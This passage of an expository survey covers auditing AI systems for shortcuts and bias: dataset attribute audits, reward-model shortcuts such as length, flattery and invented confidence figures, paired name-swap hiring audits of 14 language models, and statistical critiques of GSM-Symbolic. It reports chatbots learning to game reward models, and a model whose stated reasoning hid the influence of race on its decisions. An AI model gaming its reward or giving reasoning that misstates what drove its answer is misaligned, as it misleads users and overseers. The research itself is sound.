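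In 5,201 passages from medical records, used for three tasks in recognising stigmatising language about patients, medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of the tasks. That doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because the specialties had very different patients. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. Whether staff took a measurement can depend on the hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition.

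G-AUDIT examines only recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic, where rulers often appeared beside the growths, with images from a general skin clinic. If the records don't mention the rulers, G-AUDIT can point to them only indirectly, by flagging the clinic. Medically relevant attributes can also score high on both measures, so an expert has to decide which high-scoring attributes are shortcuts.

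A high score also does not show that a particular model uses the attribute. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, does however provide some evidence that the scores are informative. In a check against hundreds of trained models, it reliably detected planted marks that were almost invisible but distorted the models' answers.

For text, UNMASK does not need recorded attributes because it has a language model propose rules. In CivilComments, a simpler search for the single words most closely linked to toxicity returned ten insults and none of the eight identities. The ten features from UNMASK covered all of the identities except "male" and "female", though it had no access to the identity labels.

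### Shortcuts in reward models

A *reward model* scores the answers of another model. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has chosen the better one, and then use its scores to train a chatbot or to select among its answers. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's estimate that people would prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

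If two answers, A and B, are equally good and a stock phrase adds 1 point to A's score, the estimated probability that A is preferred rises from 50% to 73%. A chatbot trained on these scores learns to use the phrase, so one shortcut in a reward model can spread to every model trained with it.

Something similar happened at OpenAI, where mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality caused the rise by accidentally favouring metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and training then spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty signal. But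 GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Reward models can use length and style as shortcuts for judging answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which people preferred one answer but the style favored the other. Four models chose the preferred answer in only 20% to 36% of the pairs and the fifth in 51%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The team then edited one of the models, RM-Mistral-7B, to weaken its response to features such as length and flattery. Chatbots trained with the edited version were less wordy and less flattering than those trained with the original, and a separate model judged their answers to be about as good. This is direct evidence that chatbots learn these shortcuts from the reward model.

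Crude cues can mislead a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that switched to the wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The only changes were a sentence calling the wrong answer helpful and safe and a warning attached to the right one.

### RewardExplainer

Atticus Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy published a system in 2026 in which language models repeatedly propose possible biases in a reward model and test them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, go further and train a language model to make better proposals. Their method, published in September, works on pairs of answers to the same question:

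1. The explainer reads both answers and proposes features that might have earned one of them the higher score.
2. Another language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited answers. A proposal passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
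4. The explainer trains on the results, so that it learns to prefer the kind of proposal that passes.

For three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Any change in the right direction counts, however small. If the edits moved the scores up and down at random, about 25% of proposals would pass, so many of the successes could be luck.

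As with UNMASK, the edits can change more than the chosen feature. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed feature was answering directly before giving any background. The lower-scoring answer rambled about mammals and contradicted itself on whether cattle have wings. When the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But this edit also made the answer more clearly correct, and a good reward model should give a higher score for that.

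To look for shortcuts, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a feature only if it passed in both directions and the reward model preferred the answer that people had rejected. Merging similar features left six. They illustrate these with a question about a model that was previously 68% accurate. After an update, its expected accuracy is about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

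| Feature | How it changes the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in other words |
| Polished, prestigious style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Mirroring the user's context | Begins by restating the earlier 68% and the update |
| Broadening the scope | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive wording | "You should expect" instead of "You can expect" |
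| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

One of the last two features makes the answer sound more certain and the other makes it sound less certain, so a test that treated confidence as a single feature might have found no effect. Stating uncertainty is often good, but the 80–90% here has no basis in the question. The 2-point variation does, and including it would have improved the answer. The shortcut is therefore to reward answers that look carefully estimated without checking where their numbers come from.

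Fifty pairs from one reward model can't show how common these shortcuts are, and He and colleagues don't report how much each of the six raises the score. To test whether the features are useful for repairing the model, they wrote the features into answers that people had rejected and retrained the reward model on the new pairs mixed with ordinary ones. For comparison, they retrained another copy on the same number of ordinary pairs alone.

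| Accuracy of RM-Mistral-7B | Original | Ordinary pairs | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench (answers that exploit shortcuts) | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| JudgeBiasBench (biased judgements) | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| JudgeBench (general ability) | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary training data accounts for 6.0 of the 8.5 points gained. On JudgeBiasBench, it accounts for only 1.1 of 5.5, so that gain is better evidence that the search found features that matter. The gains were much smaller for another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which started with higher scores on both tests.

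### Patterns in RewardBench2

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. They searched each of its six subsets for features associated with the chosen or rejected answers. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length and formatting, mostly in the rejected answers. Markdown headings helped predict which answers were chosen or rejected in the factual accuracy subset, as did a teacher-like opening in the mathematics subset. Length was also predictive in the Ties subset, with an odds ratio of 2.0.

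The strongest link was in the safety part, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. The proportion of these answers with the same label was 1.00 to two decimal places. With no exceptions, the odds ratio would be infinite, so 161 probably reflects rounding or a correction for empty cells and is best read as "very large". The link is partly legitimate because refusing a dangerous request is often right, much as "awful" is a proper sign of a bad review. The apology is more suspicious, because a refusal can be just as safe without one.

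Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run any reward model on these pairs, so these results describe only the data. A reward model could score well on the safety part by relying on apologies. A tester could check for this by deleting the apology from a refusal, keeping the refusal itself, and comparing the model's scores for the two versions.

In the sixth part, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features passed the statistical filter. Either this part has no such clues, or it has clues that UNMASK can't express as a line of code, such as a difference in tone.

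## Testing for unfair treatment by swapping names and other identity details

Testers can suspect that a model uses an applicant's race or gender without running an automatic search. They can check with a *paired audit*, which compares the model's decisions on two applications that differ only in a detail that signals group identity, such as a name. For example, changing the name from Emily to Lakisha is a minimal edit that should not change the decision of a program that screens job applications.

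### Fictitious résumés

Social scientists developed the method to study human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They picked names that were much more common among White babies than Black babies in Massachusetts birth records, or the reverse, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but weren't recognised as such by many people.

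Employers would have noticed the same résumé arriving under two names, so most advertisements got four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé of each kind was randomly chosen to carry a Black-sounding name, and the other carried a White-sounding name. Over thousands of résumés, this makes the two groups equally well qualified on average. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

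*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a much larger experiment, with over 83,000 applications sent to 108 large companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

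Language models are easier to audit because a tester can submit exactly the same résumé under both names. The model has no record of the first application when it processes the second, provided each is sent in a separate conversation.

### Individual fairness and equal rates

*Individual fairness* is the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. In its usual formal version, any two applicants x and x′ must satisfy

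D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

where M(x) is the model's decision about x, D measures how far apart two decisions are, and d measures how far apart the applicants are in the respects that matter for the job. The hard part is agreeing on d, since people differ over how many years of experience a certificate is worth. A paired audit avoids this problem. If only the name differs, d is zero, so the decisions must be the same.

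A different standard compares average rates between groups. Suppose a model reads 1,000 résumés, once with a White-coded name and once with a Black-coded name (names that most people associate with those groups), and accepts 300 under each type of name. If it accepts the same 300 résumés both times, it meets both standards. If only 200 are the same, both rates are still 30%, but the name changed the decision on 200 résumés (100 accepted only under the White-coded name and 100 only under the Black-coded name).

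A model can make the same decision for applicants who differ only in name and still accept groups at different rates, for example if it requires a degree that fewer members of one group have. A paired audit that swaps names would not detect this difference, because both applicants in each pair have the degree or neither does. Whether the requirement is fair depends on whether the job needs the degree.

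### A paired audit of 14 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in the candidate's first and last name.

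The team prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen, answering only "yes" or "no". The prompt included the company, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by one candidate's profile. The models always gave their most probable answer, and the team switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family. To test for gender bias, the team made male and female versions of every profile, which gave 48,048 pairs.

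In the table, a positive gap favours White-coded or male names, and a negative gap favours Black-coded or female names. The flip rate is for the racial pairs.

| Model | Year | Only White-coded name got "yes" | Only Black-coded name got "yes" | Racial gap in points (95% interval) | Flip rate | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 5.8% | +1.92 |
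| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
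| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 6.9% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 2.3% | −0.18 |
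| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 5.9% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-coded names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, no longer show a clear gap after a strict correction for testing 14 models at once. The gender results have a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten later models favoured women, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap.

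Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. The later results are fairly consistent across eight developers, but the earlier result comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model was also unusually lenient, answering "yes" for 91% of candidates, compared with 13% to 81% for the others. Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after post-training in this experiment.

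They also report that models with a larger racial gap tend to have a larger gender gap in the corresponding direction, which would be consistent with a common cause. The correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both figures, but about −0.1 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the later models provide no evidence for the link.

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. Gao and colleagues say the model's gap is larger, but they use a figure of 1.6 points for the human gap. The comparison is loose with either figure, because the employers contacted only 24% of applicants.

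### McNemar's test

If both members of a pair get the same answer, the pair adds equally to both groups' acceptance rates. Only *discordant pairs*, whose two members receive different decisions, can create a gap. Let b be the number in which only the White-coded name gets "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-coded name does. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is

(b − c) / 24,024 = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

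If the model had no overall preference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. With 1,396 tosses, the expected count is 698 each way, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is almost 14 standard deviations too high. *McNemar's test* expresses the same comparison as a single number:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If there were no preference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain a value of 186.

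The test treats the pairs as independent, but four pairs share each job posting. If a model is unusually lenient for one job, the results for that job's four pairs may be related. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues drew postings at random, keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap 2,000 times. The spread of those results gives the intervals in the table. This adjustment did not change any of the main conclusions.

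### Flips that cancel out

The gap measures whether a model favours one group overall, whereas the flip rate counts changes in either direction. GPT-OSS-120B's decisions flipped in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo's, but 1,382 of the flips went one way and 1,421 the other, so its gap is only 0.16 points (χ² is about 0.5).

An applicant might reasonably care more about how often changing the name flips the decision. GPT-OSS-120B gave "yes" to about 13% of candidates, but gave "no" to about 45% of those same candidates under the other name. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which rejected few people, the figure is only about 4% for White-coded names and 2% for Black-coded ones.

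Opposite biases can cancel among employers too. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between male and female applicants, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an applicant of either sex could still be treated unfairly at a particular company.

A high flip rate alone is not evidence of racial bias, however. Models on shared servers can give different answers to identical requests even when they are set to pick the most probable word, and Gao and colleagues did not repeat any requests to measure this. Random variation produces about as many flips in each direction, so it raises the flip rate but not the expected gap. A tester can repeat requests and also replace one White-coded name with another. If that replacement flips as many decisions as changing a White-coded name to a Black-coded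 one, the flips reflect a general sensitivity to names rather than race, though the decisions are still arbitrary.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used repeated runs in this way. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of résumés bearing names from eight combinations of race and gender, and each summary was run twice. Two summaries of the same résumé shared slightly fewer words when the names differed than when only the random seed differed. Average differences between groups were tiny, at less than one word in length and 0.01 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, its decisions varied with the name but didn't consistently favour a group. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability" and warn that audits of group averages can miss it.

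### The same model can favour different groups

The direction of a gap can also depend on which decision the model is making. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in the callback audit, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had it estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. The study tested five models, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert, and the male versions had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations, by 1% to 2.8%.

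These versions had identical work histories, education and skills, but they differed in more than the name. One version might describe a woman as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while another described a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer could have legitimate reasons to pay these two people differently.

Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment to separate the two influences, using 300 résumés and four models. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played a recruiter, but in only one when they played an expert. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

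### Proxies for identity

A *proxy* is a feature that lets someone infer a person's group even if the group isn't stated. Many employers remove names from applications to prevent discrimination, but the rest of a résumé can contain plenty of proxies.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on Singaporean résumés without names. They wrote a neutral résumé for each of 100 jobs, then made 40 versions of each by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The details came from stereotypes of four ethnic groups and two genders. A version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, a robotics club or baking.

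The team asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess each person's group from different parts of the section, to find out which details revealed it. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it.

| Details included | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
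| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender emerged from several weaker clues together. Gemini was never asked to guess ethnicity from the other details alone, so removing the languages might not hide it. Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Beyond the Name* that models could often infer ethnic background even when every résumé listed the same language, although screening scores barely differed.

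Tan and colleagues then had the models score all 41 résumés for each job. The qualifications were the same, so all 41 should have tied for the top score, but on average a group's versions reached it only about 30% of the time. The difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was much smaller, about 6 points. Most of the variation therefore came from the models' sensitivity to irrelevant details, and only part of it was associated with ethnicity or gender.

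The ranking of groups was fairly consistent between models. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest, and those associated with Malay and Indian women lowest. When the models instead compared each version directly with the neutral résumé, Chinese men again did best and Indian candidates did worst. The team ran these comparisons in both orders, because models can favour whichever résumé comes first.

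Some of the details might matter for the job. A robotics club suggests technical interests, and an employer in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. The ranking of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, which makes technical interests a less likely explanation. In a separate test where only the language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models, but this doesn't show whether the models favoured an ethnic group or a useful language.

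Address is another possible proxy. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that applicants from Whiter, richer or better-educated neighbourhoods got more callbacks. Black applicants gained no more from these addresses than White applicants did. Dialect can have a similar effect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English.

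### Bias that appears only in realistic prompts

Auditing a model with a short, artificial prompt may reveal little about its behaviour in a real hiring system. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models with simple prompts that included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The models showed little or no bias on average across the four instructions.

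They kept the instructions against discrimination but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from about 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

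The effect was hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) A stricter standard could make more candidates borderline, so that a slight preference decides the outcome, but this wouldn't explain why the company details alone had an effect.

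Meta's description also praised diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same. Similar gaps appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The tester learned what had influenced the answer by changing the input, as in the experiments with hints.

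In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Models with downloadable weights favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Because a college can indicate prestige and location as well as race, Karvonen and Marks checked whether race was involved. They used a separate set of texts to find the average difference between the models' internal numbers for Black and White people. They then removed this difference from the models' internal numbers, which greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges. This suggests that the models treated the college partly as a sign of race.

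Realistic details don't always produce a measurable bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, using six ways of asking for a decision. It found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with protected castes. However, one percentage point is only about two of the 210 résumés, so gaps as small as most of those in the 14-model audit would be hard to detect.

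### Questions that compare groups

Tests outside hiring often have no job application to edit. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) instead used general questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as whether men or women are lazier. They changed 385 questions in six ways. Four added a sentence before the question, one replaced a word with the negation of its opposite ("dishonest" became "not honest"), and one swapped the order of the groups. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, checked that the meaning stayed the same.

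GPT-4o-mini declined to choose between men and women when given the original question, but it chose men when the question included an added sentence about the degrading portrayal of both. Across six models, the altered questions produced 5% to 26% more biased answers than the originals.

Consistency alone would be a poor test, because a model that calls men lazier every time is consistent. Salimian and colleagues also classified each answer as biased or unbiased, which can be difficult. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked why Native American people have more sexually transmitted infections than Pacific Islanders. It refused to answer until a preamble described the question as academic, then cited poverty, poor access to health care and historical trauma. The researchers count this as a failure because the model accepted the question's premise, but the answer could also be read as a reasonable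 attempt to explain a health disparity, if the disparity exists.

Medical questions avoid some of this ambiguity because they have right answers, but a patient's gender can be medically relevant. In the exam questions that Yang and colleagues edited, changing the patient's gender flipped the answer barely more often than paraphrasing did.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent audit of software that screens job applicants or employees considered for promotion. The audit must at least test for *disparate impact*, meaning different outcomes for different groups. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such software only if it has been audited within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department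 began enforcing the law in July 2023.

AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* summarises the city's rules, which call for selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's racial gap corresponds to a ratio of about 0.99, despite the decisions that changed with the name. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap gives a ratio of about 0.79 for men, just under the traditional warning level of 0.8 in US employment guidelines. With real applicants, a low ratio could also come from differences in qualifications, which a paired audit rules out.

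Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described gaps in enforcement. An Illinois law on AI in employment took effect in January 2026, but by mid-June the state had postponed work on the detailed rules.

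Employers and software companies can also face lawsuits under older discrimination laws. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes recruitment software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

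## False results produced by the test itself

Garbled paraphrases caused many of the false alarms in metamorphic testing, and a tester can catch most of them by reading a few examples. Faults in an experiment's design are harder to notice because each question can look reasonable by itself. Such faults played a part in three recent disputes: whether language models can reason about school mathematics, whether they prefer Anglo job applicants, and whether the direction of their bias depends on how the tester asks.

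### New names and numbers in school mathematics

GSM8K is a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. Because it is public, its questions may be in models' training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) therefore turned 100 of the problems into templates and used a program to fill each one with new names and numbers 50 times. They tested 25 models on the 100 originals and the 5,000 variants.

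Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9b-it, for example, solved 87% of the originals and 79.1% of the variants. GPT-4o's score hardly changed (95% and 94.9%). Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

Some of the published scores look like copying errors. In five cases, a model's average and standard deviation on the variants are identical before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The largest drop (24.4 points for Gemma-7b) and the largest rise (13.6 points for Llama3-8b) both come from these cases. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7b's score fell by only 0.3 points, and Llama3-8b's fell by 7.6 points instead of rising.

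### Why 50 variants are not 50 problems

A model that can't work with percentages will tend to fail all 50 variants of a problem that needs them. In the new runs, Gemma-2-27b-it got every variant right or every variant wrong on 56 of the 100 problems. If its errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on about one problem in a thousand. The 5,000 variants therefore provide much less information than 5,000 separate problems would.

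The one-sample t-test that Mirzadeh and colleagues used makes the drops look far more certain than they are. They arranged the variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every problem. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on these sets averaged 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the average is accurate to about 3.4/√50 = 0.5 points. The t-test treats the score on the originals, 88%, as exact, which puts it 12 standard errors above the average. But the originals are also a single set of 100 questions, and a single set's score typically differs from the average by about 3.4 points. The drop of 5.9 points is 1.7 times that, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

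Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They tested each model separately and found a significant drop in only 3 of the 25. One of the three was Gemma-7b, whose published score is doubtful.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that anyone who understands a problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so any variation is a bad sign. That is a fair point about consistency. Most of the models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain why they solved a problem about one person and failed the same problem about another. But this inconsistency doesn't show that familiarity inflated the scores on the original questions.

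Długosz and colleagues compared originals and variants with a *mixed model*, a statistical model that allows for groups of related observations. In the notation of statistical software, it reads

Correct ~ Variant + (1 | problem)

In words, the chance of a correct answer depends on whether the question is a variant, and each problem has its own level of difficulty, which all its versions share. As an equation,

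log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + b · Variant

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's general level, u is the adjustment for the particular problem, and Variant is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The number b then measures how much harder a variant is than the original *of the same problem*. For phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, b corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.23. If phi-2 has an 80% chance of solving some original (odds of 4 to 1), its odds on a variant are 4 × 0.23 = 0.92, or a 48% chance.

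The team measured the uncertainty by refitting the model on 2,000 random redraws of the problems. Each redraw kept all versions of a problem together, as the 14-model hiring audit did with job postings. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop at the 5% level.

Even if no model had really changed, on average about one of the 20 tests would be significant by chance. Długosz and colleagues therefore also applied the *Holm correction*, which multiplies the smallest of the 20 probabilities by 20, the next by 19 and so on. This raised Phi-3.5-mini's probability from 1.3% to 25%, and only phi-2's drop remained significant.

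The other 19 models may still have got worse. Scores fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20, but the estimates for individual models are very imprecise. For Gemma-2-27b-it, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14, a severe drop, to 1.81, a clear improvement. The 19 drops are also not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those were a little easier than their variants, nearly every score would fall.

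### Larger numbers in the variants

The original problems were probably easier than the variants. Ivanova and colleagues looked at the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, a problem about a child's toys. The original has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it cannot produce the original problem. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants as a whole contain larger numbers than the originals.

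Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that models handle numbers of this size almost perfectly. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of the calculations in its written solutions right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But this small difference grows over several calculations. If a problem takes four, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% on GSM8K to 93.4% on the variants. That 2.3-point loss is a modest part of the 7.9-point drop first reported for this model, but most of the 3.4-point drop in the new runs.

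When Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size to the mixed model, four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant. They attribute these cases to the larger numbers, which is only partly convincing. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so the numbers probably do explain much of its drop. Gemma-2b's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so the numbers probably explain little of its drop, even though the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08 and the result was no longer significant.

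The clearest evidence about arithmetic comes from phi-2, the model whose drop in accuracy is best established. It solved 60.0% of the original problems and 39.7% of the variants when it did its own calculations, but 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants when it wrote a short program for a computer to run. Apparently, it could work out what to calculate for both sets but made mistakes with the larger numbers.

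A tester who alters a problem should draw the new numbers from a range that includes the old ones and check that the new version isn't harder for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The analysis should treat each problem and all its variants as one unit.

### Extra clauses that might matter

The re-evaluation left out the most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave each problem an extra clause that was meant to be irrelevant. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

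GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop from the original problems was significant for all 25 models, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of statistical test.

The drop in accuracy reported in 2024 may depend on whether the clauses added to the questions were really irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) recreated the test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 clauses in the style of the published examples, and the full set produced almost the same drop. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the clauses were irrelevant. In a typical rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which changes the total. On the 117 questions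 with irrelevant clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points of accuracy, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

With only 117 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points for a model that scores 95%, and somewhat more because several questions share a template. The test could therefore have missed a small loss, but not one of 30 points. The filter may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to dismiss. When Claude Opus did the filtering instead, it kept 36% of the clauses, three times as many, but again no model showed a significant loss.

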